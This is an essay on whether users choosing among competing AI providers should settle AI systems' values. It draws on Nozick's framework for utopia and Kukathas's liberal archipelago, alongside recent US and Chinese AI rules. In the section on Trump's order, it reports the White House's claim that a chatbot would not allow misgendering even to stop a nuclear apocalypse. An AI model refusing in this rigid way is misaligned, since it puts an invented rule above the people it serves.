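# Market pluralism as a meta-utopia for AI values, and its liberal critics

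## Who should set an AI system's values, and the market answer

Market pluralism about artificial intelligence is the view that users should settle what AI systems value by choosing among competing providers. A provider is any organisation that offers an AI system to users and decides its values, which are the priorities and limits that show in what the system says, refuses and does. People pick a system whose values suit them and leave when it stops suiting them, and no parliament, agency or company fixes one set of values for everybody. The idea's two philosophical models are Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, a "meta-utopia" in which people with incompatible ideals each live in the community they like best, and Chandran Kukathas's liberal archipelago, a free society of many self-governing groups that tolerate one another. Most of the critics also dislike imposed values, but they doubt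 that customers choose on terms free, equal or democratic enough to settle what AI systems should value.

### How an AI system comes to have values

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its first values more or less by accident. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing, and it absorbs attitudes along with grammar and facts. In a second stage, people, or other models working from written instructions, compare its answers, and developers adjust it to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the raters favour answers that send people to a doctor over answers that name a dose, the model tends to do the same for every user.

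Some developers publish the standard they train towards. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. A provider can then steer the finished model with system instructions, which the model receives before the user's message and the user usually never sees. A few paragraphs of these instructions can turn one model into a terse coding helper or a tutor in Catholic doctrine. Filters may then block some of the output.

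Vought (2025), a federal budget official, lists these points of control in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which tells US agencies what they might ask a vendor about. The list covers the main training run and later training, system prompts (especially for questions where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation), the kinds of output that filters restrict, and any changes made to comply with foreign or US state regulations. Vought also notes that agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators, who may add their own instructions, training and filters. Two products that run on the same model can therefore have different values.

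An AI system may also behave differently from what its developer has written down. In *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (Lehrer, 2025), Eli Lehrer, president of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government, complains that Claude, despite its constitution, wavered between absolutism and compassion when asked whether comforting lies are ever right. He gives no transcript or count, so this is an anecdote. But researchers generally accept that training does not perfectly produce the intended behaviour, and this matters for a market because the system's actual behaviour is what affects customers.

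People dispute an AI system's values because many ordinary requests have more than one defensible answer. Suppose a physician tells an assistant that he gave a patient the wrong dose and that she has recovered and doesn't know, then asks what to tell her. Lehrer observes that medical ethics obliges a physician to confess an error, while his lawyer is obliged to tell him to keep quiet. One provider could train its assistant to press for prompt disclosure and help draft the apology, and another could have its assistant tell the physician to call a lawyer before speaking to the patient. Each provider can cite a respectable professional code, and more facts about the dose would not settle which answer is right. Refusing to help doesn't avoid the problem, since silence leaves the patient uninformed. Each provider would also give its chosen answer to every physician who asks.

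### The fear of an official ideology

Market pluralism is a response to the fear that whoever controls the state, even a temporary majority, will build their own convictions into everyone's AI. The standard examples are two governments.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that satisfy two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and candour about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output, unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them. The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as the ideology to keep out, and associates it with concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. According to the White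 House, the order responds to real incidents in which an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a chatbot would not allow misgendering someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Trump complained that companies had already written an ideology into AI, but his remedy favors the opposite side. A model takes a side whether it presents systemic racism as an established finding or as dogma, and his order directs federal buyers to be suspicious of models that do the first.

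The order formally covers only procurement, though, and its text counsels hesitancy about regulating private models. A government that buys software is a customer, and market pluralists expect some customers to have strong preferences. The order also allows ideological output when the user asks for it. But Trump wanted more than a purchasing rule. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) described the order as an encouragement to censor chatbots and likened it to China's state-driven approach. Whether the pressure reaches ordinary users depends on whether a provider keeps one model for all its customers or sets up a separate configuration for federal ones. A separate configuration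 is possible, since Vought lists customisable system instructions among the controls that agencies may ask about.

As of late October 2026 the policy remains in force, with one part loosened and another tightened. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their contracting policies, and his memo lapses after two years unless his office extends it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, faulted it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, then issued its own contract clause, mandatory from 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and now asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. It kept the right to test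 models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, identified the central problem when she told FedScoop, for *‘Hallelujah’*, that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". The executive order still binds the agencies.

The Pentagon chose the opposite approach a day after that clause took effect. In a 20 October memo, it declared compliance mandatory and supplied template contract language, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about an offending output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

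Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A user there who dislikes one chatbot's politics can switch to another, but that chatbot is subject to the same article.

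China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement has intensified this year, driven by labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. One set of rules, adopted jointly by five state bodies, covers chatbots designed for lasting emotional relationships and bars providers from, among other things, inducing dependence and psychologically controlling users. Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec z miłością do chatbota?*, a Polish newspaper report, states that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent afterwards switched off custom characters in their general chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. Dedicated companion apps tightened their limits and age checks, and one of them, Miaoshi, closed.

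These companion rules are a poor example of ideology, since plenty of liberals would back protection against engineered dependence. But they do show how one decision by the state can change three competing products in the same way. The same report describes a 25-year-old doctoral student who kept her virtual boyfriend by building a private interface to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China, and reaching it through a VPN. She relied on another country's market. American users unhappy with Trump's order don't need such a workaround, because the order leaves private providers free to offer what they like.

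### The market answer and its present-day advocates

Under the market answer, providers may give their AI systems different values, and users may choose among them and leave. The state enforces common rules, such as those against fraud and violence, but otherwise stays out of the choice of values. The full argument also needs premises about competition, information and how easily users can leave, which this summary takes for granted. The market answer is a claim about how AI values should be set, not a forecast. Someone may predict that customers and regulators will shape AI values more than developers' own convictions do, because firms that ignore their customers lose them, and still think this is a bad way to set those values.

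Lehrer comes closest to defending the market answer outright. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that genuine goods conflict and that no calculation can reconcile them, so any single mandatory code ends in coercion. He wants general-purpose systems to develop differing moral temperaments within the law, even offensive ones, and he wants the law to police what AI systems do, not what they appear to think. He argues that codes such as the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights and the EU's AI Act turn from guidance into orthodoxy once they bind everyone. He can also point to existing products such as Magisterium AI, which answers from Catholic teaching and declines to speculate on questions that divide the Church. Rebbe.io, a Jewish assistant, will discuss dietary law at length but will not recommend a kosher restaurant, because that would blur the line between a legal judgment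 and a mere preference.

His pluralism has limits that a stricter libertarian might not accept. He thinks systems that act on their own in surgery, litigation or civil engineering should follow their profession's code and pass rigorous certification, though a private body could do the certifying. His physician would get one answer from a licensed medical system and possibly another from a general assistant. In his account, systems get their temperaments from the feedback of trainers and users as well as from customers shopping around. He also relies heavily on a safety argument, that diverse systems act as firebreaks where identical ones would all share a single design flaw. That holds only to the extent that the systems really differ, and firms that train on much the same text by much the same methods may produce differently branded systems with the same faults.

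Other advocates start from the question of who should control very powerful AI. In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, the writer elsiejang1 traces how researchers long organised their thinking around what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton, one dominant agent that shapes the course of civilisation. If a singleton is coming, everything depends on getting its values right. In the rival picture, called Plural, almost everyone uses capable AI from many sources, and safety comes from widely spread power and mutual checks. Its defenders admit that this will bring accidents and misuse. They put the burden of proof on those who would concentrate AI in trustworthy hands, because concentrated power has led to a century of catastrophes, while the evidence for runaway AI so far consists mostly of thought experiments. The obvious objection is that spreading a dangerous capability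 widely, as with biological weapons, makes nobody safer, and the general record of plural societies does not answer it.

A plural world in this sense still falls short of market pluralism, because it requires only many systems, which need not have many values or values that users chose. elsiejang1 gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Over a million agents registered within days, but they were overwhelmingly copies of the same Claude model running through the same software. Competition might also weaken values, if providers that give up a costly scruple win customers from those that keep it. In a talk that elsiejang1 summarises, the researcher Beren Millidge answers this worry with an observation from ecology: once a strategy becomes too common, others gain by specialising against it, so ruthless competition has produced diversity. The analogy is suggestive, but it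 is about organisms, and AI firms may not behave the same way.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and writing in a personal capacity, give a third argument for pluralism. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* they reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. They treat disagreement as permanent and borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing a quilt. Each community is a patch with its own norms, and an AI system fails when it behaves inappropriately for the community it is in.

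Leibo and colleagues think courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold the patches together, along with occasional coercion, as when the US federal government enforced school desegregation. They also stress that groups press their norms on outsiders. Their example is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The couple can get a cake from another baker, but that leaves open whether the first may refuse, which is a question about the common rules. They differ here from Lehrer, who relies mainly on competition under existing law, and from the defenders of a plural world, who rely on dispersed power. The quilt is evidence that serious researchers accept deep pluralism about AI values, but it gives little support to the idea that customers should settle those values.

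### Exit, voice and the four positions

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways people can respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave it, which he calls exit, or try to change it from within by complaint, protest or vote, which he calls voice. Market pluralism relies chiefly on exit. A subscriber who dislikes an assistant's values cancels and signs up elsewhere. Voice would mean trying to get the provider to change the assistant. Hirschman also thought that easy exit can weaken voice, and democratic critics use this claim against market pluralism.

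The federal government has considerable power both to object to an AI system's outputs and to end the contract. Under the Pentagon's templates, officials can send notice of an output they object to and expect an answer in 15 business days. If the contractor refuses to correct the fault, they can terminate the contract, and under Trump's order the contractor then pays the decommissioning costs. The General Services Administration's clause caps that liability at 25 per cent of the affected order. An individual user can close their account or send feedback, but the provider is free to ignore the feedback.

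Libertarians, egalitarians, republicans and democrats disagree about whether that is enough. These names refer to positions in political philosophy, not to political parties. Libertarians, of whom Nozick is the standard example, hold that people have strong rights over themselves and their property, and that the state should do little beyond protecting those rights and enforcing agreements. Market pluralism fits this view. Egalitarians hold that free exchange is fair only among people with fair shares of opportunity and resources, so they ask which options poorer customers can actually afford. Republicans, in the sense that descends from Rome, hold that people are unfree while someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. They worry about a provider that can rewrite an assistant overnight, however good its record. Democrats hold that people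 who must live under common rules should have an equal say in making them, and doubt that buying a product gives people that say.

All four are liberals in a broad sense, not the American sense of centre-left. They regard people as free and equal, expect lasting disagreement about how to live, and deny that any authority may impose a whole way of life on those who reject it. Some republicans would refuse the label, because they think liberals mistake freedom for merely being left alone, but they accept those three commitments. The position behind Article 4 of the Chinese measures is not liberal in this sense, because the state names the right values and every provider must uphold them.

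## Nozick's framework for utopia

The libertarian case for market pluralism borrows most from the last chapter of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick argues in the book that only the minimal state that libertarians favour is legitimate, and in the last chapter he answers the complaint that such a state is too dull for anyone to fight for. He replies, as he first did at a 1969 symposium, that the minimal state is the best a utopian could ask for because it has room for many utopias at once. He makes this argument independently of the theory of individual rights in the earlier chapters, so someone who rejects those rights still has to answer it.

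### Imagining worlds and leaving them

Utopia usually means the best of all possible worlds, and Nozick begins by asking for whom it is best. The world you would most like to live in is probably not the one your neighbour would pick. To be best for everyone, a utopia has to be best for each resident in that person's own judgment. Nozick turns this requirement into a thought experiment.

In Nozick's thought experiment, you can imagine any world you like and fill it with people, including people who have never existed. Every rational inhabitant can then stay or imagine a world of their own and move to it, and the people they imagine can do the same. If you make yourself king and have everyone else dig your garden, your subjects will leave for a world exactly like yours but without you. You will then have to dig the garden yourself or imagine a world they like better. The process ends only when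 someone imagines a world that nobody in it wants to leave.

Nozick calls a world that people may leave in this way an association, and a world that does not let some of them leave an "east-berlin". An association is stable when none of its members can imagine another stable association they would rather belong to. You might always prefer an association in which you were king, but it would not last, so your preference for it does not make a fairer association unstable.

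Those two words also make the definition circular, since you have to know which other associations are stable before you can judge this one. Suppose a married couple would hate to live apart, but she prefers the mountains and he prefers the coast. Their mountain home is stable if a home on the coast would not be, because then he has no stable alternative that he likes better. By the same reasoning, the coast is stable if the mountains are not, and the definition gives no reason to choose between the two verdicts. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, thinks the circularity is harmless because the definition can be unrolled step by step, though he grants that stable worlds exist only if people's rankings of worlds have a top. Unrolling doesn't help the couple, whose rankings do have a top. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog that restates the argument, leaves the two words out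 and calls a world stable if its members would rather be in no other. That definition is clearer, but it makes any fair association unstable if even one member would rather be king of another.

Nozick also forbids you to imagine people in a way that guarantees, by logic or by causes you know about, that they most want to live in your world or to do what you tell them. Without this rule, you could imagine slaves who want nothing more than to be your slaves, and they would never leave.

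### What a member can expect to get

Groups as well as individuals can leave an association. If some members would each do better in a smaller association of their own, they will leave, so a stable association contains no such group. The core, a closely related idea in economics, is the set of ways to divide what people produce that no group could improve on for all its members by leaving with its own resources.

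In a small example, Ana, Ben and Chloe can work alone, in pairs or all together, and can divide what they produce however they like. For now, each cares only about the size of their own share.

| Who works together | What they produce |
|---|---|
| Any one person alone | 10 |
| Ana and Ben | 50 |
| Ana and Chloe | 30 |
| Ben and Chloe | 30 |
| All three | 66 |

Suppose all three work together and split the product equally, 22 each. Ana and Ben then have 44 between them, but they could have 50 without Chloe. The equal association is therefore unstable, because Ana and Ben do better by leaving and taking 25 each, which drops Chloe to 10.

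Now suppose Ana and Ben get 26 each and Chloe gets 14. Ana and Ben together have 52, more than the 50 they could make as a pair. Either of them and Chloe together have 40, more than the 30 they could make as a pair, and each person has more than the 10 they could make alone. Nobody can gain by leaving, alone or with someone else, so this association is stable.

Ana, Ben and Chloe can produce 66 together, and Ana and Ben can produce 50 without Chloe, so she adds 16. If she asked for 17, Ana and Ben would have 49 left and would be better off without her. This is why a member tends to get no more than he or she adds. By the same calculation, the limit for Ana and Ben is 36 each.

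Nozick goes further and says that in a stable association everyone receives exactly what they add, unless they all agree on some other principle. If one association gives you less than you add, another can gain by offering you a little more. Since you can imagine as many rival associations as you please, the offers rise until they reach your full contribution. Ana, Ben and Chloe have no rivals bidding for them, and their contributions add up to 88 when there is only 66 to share, so they can't all receive their full contributions. For them, each person's contribution is only an upper limit on their share. Nozick admits that his argument is intuitive and that the economists' theorems about the core do not carry over directly to his more complicated model.

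Nozick also admits that there may be no stable association at all. This would happen in the example if every pair could produce 50 and the three together still produced 66. To keep any two from leaving, each pair would have to receive at least 50. Adding up the three pairs counts everybody twice, so the three would need 75 between them. If Ana and Ben go off with 25 each, Chloe, who has only 10 alone, can offer Ana 30 and keep 20 for herself. Ben then has a reason to make an offer of his own, and so on without end. Nozick's own example is a community whose total benefit grows with the square of its size. Everyone would do better in a larger community, so people would keep leaving for bigger ones.

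Nozick is optimistic because people in an association do more than divide a product. A person can gain a great deal from living among others while they give up almost nothing. He expects gifted people to want gifted company and thinks nobody would choose to be a "queen bee" among inferiors, but this is a guess about human nature, and many people have wanted that position.

People can also agree to ignore contributions. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all believe in equal shares, a split of 22 each will be stable. It lasts only while they all believe this, because anyone who stops can leave for an association that distributes according to contribution. Members who add little therefore depend on the convictions of members who add a lot. Nozick himself says that some principles a whole population might accept would be atrocious, so a stable association may be good only by its members' standards.

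### From imagined worlds to real associations

In the real world, the model corresponds to a range of communities that people can enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish and reshape as they like. Nozick calls this the framework. People may attempt any way of life within it, provided they do not force it on others. Nozick describes it as a meta-utopia, the environment in which people can try out utopias.

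Bader gives the term a stricter meaning. An association is utopian if it is stable, meaning that its members consider it the best one available, and a framework is a meta-utopia if every association in it is utopian. On this definition, setting up the framework does not immediately produce a meta-utopia, because many people may still live in communities they dislike. Nozick would not object to this, since he says that ten minutes after the framework began, things would be no different from now, and that anything worth praising would grow from many people's choices over a long time.

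Nozick acknowledges that real life also differs from the model. You can't create the companions you would like, and too few people may share your ideal to form a community. Communities interfere with one another. It takes time and money to find out what other communities are like and to move to one, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

According to Bader, two of these differences, the cost of moving and coercion, create a problem for the definition of utopia itself. Suppose Chloe, whose share is 14, hears of a neighbouring group that would give her 20, but moving would cost her 8. She stays, so her association looks stable although she knows of a better one. She would also stay if a guard stopped her from leaving. A real association therefore counts as utopian only if people would stay even when leaving was free and nobody stopped them. This is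 hard to observe, because a community that loses no members may suit them well or may just be hard to leave. The same is true of an AI provider that loses no customers.

Nozick therefore has a central authority stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes that they can't settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. Kukathas later built his liberal archipelago around this right. But Nozick gives no general rule for hard cases about leaving. A community may have paid for a young woman's training on the understanding that she would use it there. A man may want to leave a family that depends on him or escape a punishment he has earned. Children need to learn what else the world offers, but their parents may think it vital that they don't hear about a sexually permissive community a hundred miles away.

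A community's rules can be as illiberal as its members please. Members may censor books or regulate sex, and a communist settlement may refuse to let anyone opt out of equal sharing while remaining a member. Nozick would not let a state do these things. He thinks communities differ from states because their members live face to face and can't avoid daily contact with whatever offends them, and because a community can own its land jointly. He doesn't know what the majority in an ordinary village may ban on its public streets, and leaves the question open.

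Nozick is more worried about a community that changes after people have joined. Telling someone to accept a community's rules or live elsewhere is much harsher when they have spent decades there than when they are thinking of moving in. His remedy is a contract in which new members can insist on compensation if the community later departs from an agreed pattern, and can use the money to leave. This protects people who foresee the risk and whom the community wants badly enough to accept their terms.

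### Why many communities and not one

Nozick's framework would be pointless if a single community suited everybody, which he finds incredible. He asks the reader to picture Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the baseball player Yogi Berra, Buddha, Frank Sinatra, Ayn Rand, Picasso and Moses all living in any one utopia ever described. Would it be rural or urban, austere or luxurious? Would people marry, and who would bring up the children? His argument requires only that the best lives for different people differ too much for any single kind of community to accommodate them all, not that all ways of life are equally good.

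Even people who share values may weigh them differently. More security can mean less adventure, and more equality can mean giving up some liberty, and everyone is unlikely to agree on one way to make these tradeoffs. Communities that balance these values differently give each person a chance to find one close to their own preferred balance. Nozick expects critics to call this the smorgasbord conception of utopia, and he replies that they must prefer a town with one restaurant and one dish on the menu.

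He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that one kind of society is best for everyone, and asks how anyone would discover it. A *design device* produces a single result from a plan, as when some clever people work out the ideal society and build it. A *filter device* starts with many candidates and removes the bad ones. Filtering suits people who do not know exactly what they are looking for, because it takes less knowledge to recognise a failure than to specify a success. Nozick asks us to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether our own planners are in a much better position.

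In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by living in them and leaving or changing those they find defective. Some communities empty and others split, while successful ones attract members and imitators. People get better ideas for new communities from the good ones that survive, and they become harder to please once they have seen better, so both the communities and the filtering improve. People can also retry a failed idea if conditions have changed, whereas biological evolution can't easily recover a lost mutation. Each community can still start from somebody's plan, but people live under that plan only if they choose to.

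In this chapter, Nozick comes closest to describing a market in a footnote about genetic engineering. He complains that biologists worry about which types of person they should produce and who should control the process, but overlook a "genetic supermarket", in which parents would order what they wanted within certain moral limits and no central body would decide what future people are like. Market pluralism applies the same idea to the values of AI systems.

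The filter works well only if it rejects the right communities, though, and people can leave a community for bad reasons as easily as for good ones. They can also stay and learn nothing, as Nozick allows. He concedes that other kinds of filter could work, and that our inability to write perfect rules in advance does not by itself show that each person should judge his own case. Courts also judge particular cases. Filtering is therefore a good argument against a single blueprint, but a weaker one for leaving everything to individual choice.

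### Missionaries, imperialists and the common ground

Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopians by their attitude to everyone else. Existential utopians want their pattern of life to exist so that those who like it can live by it. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to adopt their pattern, but would not force anyone. Imperialist utopians are ready to force it on people. A monastery that asks only for peace and quiet is existential, one that sends out preachers is missionary, and one that would have the police force people to attend mass is imperialist.

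Existential utopians can fully support the framework. Missionaries can support it too, since they see no value in forced conversion, though they don't especially value the framework's variety. Only imperialists have to oppose it, as long as someone disagrees with them. Nozick adds that most utopians already accept the framework for some future date, because they expect that once enough people are good and rational, they will freely choose the right way of life. The exceptions are those who think human beings are incurably corrupt and must always have the right pattern imposed on them.

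Bader finds three arguments for the minimal state in Nozick's account of utopia, and thinks none succeeds on its own. One is that the minimal state is inspiring because it is a meta-utopia. But members of a utopian association find the association itself inspiring, and it is less clear why they should care about the framework around it. People who value variety or free choice will admire the framework, but others need not. Many larger states also leave room for experiments, so even if the framework were inspiring, that would not single out the minimal state.

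The argument from common ground is better. Bader argues that the minimal state is the most extensive state compatible in principle with everyone living in the association they think best. Any larger state imposes some extra rule, and someone might want to belong to an association that breaks it. If nobody does, the rule is unnecessary. A ban on gambling, for example, denies gamblers their ideal town, but would have no effect in a society without gamblers. So anyone who believes in a utopia should agree that a minimal state would be enough once utopia arrived, even if they think people are not ready for it yet.

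Nozick's framework seems to take sides against imperialists by ruling out their utopia, but Bader answers that it rules out only what they would do to other people. They may found a community, run it by their own strict principles and go on wishing that they could conquer their neighbours. Each of them can live in the association he likes best, but they have no say over associations to which they do not belong.

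Mark Fowler's *Stability and Utopia* (1980) opens by applying to Nozick an old jibe against Darwin, that what is good in the theory is not new and what is new is not good. According to Bader, Fowler is one of several critics who wrongly suppose that the framework outlaws imperialist communities. Fowler's more serious objection is that such communities see the minimal state as forcing its own ideals on them. Keeping the peace between ways of life is one ideal among others. People who think the state should save souls or make its citizens equal must live under a framework they have not chosen, just as a dissenter in a religious state must.

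Bader grants that the framework lets people choose their association but not the framework itself. Any other framework, he says, would impose its ideals on people who wanted a different one, and having none at all would disappoint everyone except the anarchists. The minimal state differs from the alternatives because it can in principle satisfy all *self-regarding* preferences, the ones people have about their own association. It can't do this for preferences about how others live or about the common rules. If one person wants the whole country to be Catholic and another wants it to be secular, no arrangement satisfies both, but a Catholic community and a secular one can exist side by side. Utopia has to be best for each of us, so Bader counts only preferences that can all be satisfied together.

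That is a good answer to an imperialist who complains of unfairness, since he would get what he wants at other people's expense. I am less sure it answers someone with a milder wish, such as to live under laws that all citizens have had an equal say in making.

  

That wish concerns the common rules, so Bader's test sets it aside, along with the wish to conquer the neighbours. Yet Nozick himself later thought he had neglected this kind of political concern. The test also depends on counting only preferences about institutions. A man whose ideal community must include his former wife has a preference about his own association, but no framework can satisfy it if her ideal community must exclude him.

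### Reaching utopia by changing people

Bader himself raises other problems with the argument from common ground. It sets an upper limit on the state but no lower one, so it gives no reason to prefer a minimal state to something even smaller. It supplies no theory of property, although the framework's central authority is supposed to protect people's assets. And because the definition of utopia depends only on whether the people who now exist are content with their associations, a tyrant could reach a meta-utopia by killing everyone who was dissatisfied.

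He could also brainwash them. If every member ends up convinced that his association is the best one imaginable, the association is stable and therefore utopian. Most people would rather not live in a world where this happens to them, but Bader points out that the definition counts only preferences about which association to belong to. Nozick's ban on imagining willing slaves prevents this in the thought experiment, but the real world has no equivalent rule unless one brings back the individual rights that this argument was meant to avoid assuming. This matters for AI because a system that talks with its users every day may shape the preferences by which they judge it.

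Contracts cause a further conflict. Suppose someone freely promises to stay in a community for ten years but wants to leave after three. Under Nozick's theory of rights, the community may hold her to her promise. Under his definition of utopia, she is stuck in an association she no longer thinks best, and only leaving would fix that. Bader concludes that the two halves of the book use different ideas of coercion, and that the utopian half sometimes requires what the other half forbids.

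One can also reject the whole approach and say that utopia is whatever is objectively best, whether or not its inhabitants think so. Bader replies that "utopia" then becomes just a label for somebody's theory of the good, and that a society that is best for its members ought at least to be one they would recognise as best. The second point is persuasive, but it makes endorsement a further requirement alongside objective goodness and does not show that endorsement is enough on its own.

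### The framework as the best means

The remaining argument is that, in practice, the minimal state is the best way to get close to utopia, whatever utopia turns out to be. Bader thinks this may often be true but that nobody can show it by philosophical argument alone. People get stuck in associations that they would not choose if they could move freely, and the cost of moving is only one reason. They may fail to coordinate, as when a hundred families would all like to found a new village but none will go first. They may wrongly believe that a better community would collapse. Or they may know that they should leave but be too weak-willed to do it. A larger state could help with some of this, such as by paying part of the cost of moving or by subsidising experiments that people are too timid to start.

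Aiming at the best overall result also threatens the individual freedom that libertarians care about. Suppose a village can keep its school, and with it the way of life that fifty families love, only if its one teacher stays, but she wants to live somewhere else. If the goal is to get as many people as possible into the association they think best, forcing her to stay looks justified, since fifty families would keep theirs and only she would lose hers. Nozick's rights forbid this absolutely, but an argument about the best means to a goal can't establish absolute prohibitions. Nor can it determine how to weigh the teacher's loss against the families' gain without a separate moral principle.

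Bader therefore reads the chapter as supporting the minimal state, but thinks Nozick has to justify that state on other grounds. On his account, whether a larger state would bring more people closer to the life they want is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings.

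## Kukathas's liberal archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas also wants people with incompatible beliefs to live by their own rules and to be free to move. But he doesn't call the result a utopia, and his argument doesn't require people to like where they live. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) is about toleration, and in it he defends a society that would tolerate much more than most liberals would accept.

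### Conscience and the right to leave

Kukathas starts from the premise that people have a basic interest in living according to their conscience. People want very different things, but hardly anyone can bear having to do what they believe is wrong. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may have no wish to explore other ways of life or question his own, but Kukathas thinks such a person needs protection from force as much as any free-thinker does.

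Kukathas's (2008) essay *The Liberal Archipelago*, which shares the book's title, traces liberalism to the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Kukathas ranks the French philosopher Pierre Bayle above John Locke because Bayle was willing to defend religious liberty for all, while Locke excluded atheists.

Few people can follow their conscience on their own. Someone who believes in communal prayer, for example, needs a community. Freedom of association therefore follows from freedom of conscience. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of the book, Norton (2021) notes that this makes association valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom or did not freely choose their beliefs. An association's members set its rules and may enforce them on one another, and those who won't comply leave or face exclusion. Left-liberal writers tend to support special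 rights for minority groups and expect those groups to respect liberal rights internally. Norton calls the book contrarian because Kukathas rejects both positions.

For Kukathas, the main right a member holds against the group is the right to leave. Most people are born into their communities, and he doesn't require that they chose to join, only that they go along with membership and are free to leave. A member has no general claim to a vote, equal treatment or free speech inside the group.

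The archipelago in the title is a metaphor for this society. Each association is an island in a sea of mutual toleration, and people can move from one island to another or settle a new one. No single authority created or controls the whole. According to his publisher, Oxford University Press, Kukathas offers the archipelago as a better metaphor than the body politic or the ship of state, which imply a head or a captain. Unlike real islands, these can overlap, because one person may belong to a church, a trade union and a town, each with its own claims on her.

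Kukathas sees the state as one association among many, which should keep the peace among the others but not try to make them just. He thinks people disagree about justice as deeply as they disagree about God, so a state that enforces one account of justice everywhere resembles a state that enforces one religion. Suppose that in some community only sons inherit farmland. A government that requires families there to give daughters an equal share may be right about justice, but it is still forcing people to live by a doctrine they reject.

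Keeping the peace does not remove questions about justice, though. If two communities claim the same well, whoever settles the quarrel has to decide who gets the water. Kukathas can say that any settlement both sides will accept is good enough, but the weaker community may accept a bad settlement only because it would lose a fight.

### Kukathas beside Nozick

Nozick relies on individual rights in most of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* and on people's preferences in the chapter on utopia. Kukathas has doubts about using individual freedom as a foundation. In *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, Kukathas (2001) imagines a society, the Federation of Liberty, that forbids all aggression and treats private property as absolute. He argues that a belief in individual freedom can lead to two different societies, and that a lover of liberty might find neither acceptable. In one, members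 are free to join communities that take away their freedom, so illiberal communities may spread. In the other, an authority protects everyone's freedom inside every community, so it has to police private life.

Kukathas's concern for conscience gives him a reason to accept illiberal communities, and it also makes the origin of people's convictions matter less to him. Bader worried that a tyrant could satisfy Nozick's definition of utopia by brainwashing people into loving their association. Kukathas isn't defending tyrants, but he readily accepts that people get their consciences from an upbringing they didn't choose. He protects those convictions anyway, because forcing a person to act against them wrongs her in the same way however she came to hold them.

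Nozick hopes that each person will end up in the available community they consider best. Essential Scholars (2023), a series that introduces liberal thinkers, describes his framework as the most utopia anyone can reasonably expect. Kukathas promises less. A fisherman may stay on a poor and quarrelsome island all his life because his people worship there, and this meets Kukathas's standard so long as he could have left. That standard is easier to check than Nozick's, because an observer can find out whether a community holds people by force without finding out whether they would be happier somewhere else.

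Neither Nozick nor Kukathas would have the state even out wealth between associations. Nozick thinks a rich community may keep what it acquired justly, though past theft calls for a remedy. Kukathas expects groups that live differently to end up with different amounts of wealth, and thinks any power strong enough to equalise them could also run them. Egalitarians reply that poorer groups also bargain on worse terms.

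### Whether the framework needs a state

Nozick and Kukathas disagree most sharply about whether a society of many communities needs a single authority over it. Nozick says the framework for utopia "is equivalent to the minimal state". Kukathas (2012) denies this in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, an essay in *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick's Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In the same volume, its editors, Bader and Meadowcroft, summarise his doubt about Nozick's filter: people could try out communities, and copy or abandon them, without any state, so it is unclear what the minimal state adds.

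Kukathas also thinks a state would do harm. The Natural Rights Libertarian blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* gives two of his reasons. One is that a minimal state has to collect taxes, which might choke off communities that produce no significant surplus. A monastery that grows its own food and sells nothing, for example, would have to start trading to pay a tax in money, and the monks would no longer have the life they came for.

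The other reason is that a state that protects the right to leave must decide how easy leaving should be. In Nozick's example, a community has paid for a young woman's training. If the state lets the community demand the money back, some members can't afford to leave. If it doesn't, communities will be slower to train anyone. Either ruling favours some kinds of community over others, so the state is no longer neutral. In Kukathas's words, it "will never be merely a framework", because it offers a way of life of its own and has the force to defend it.

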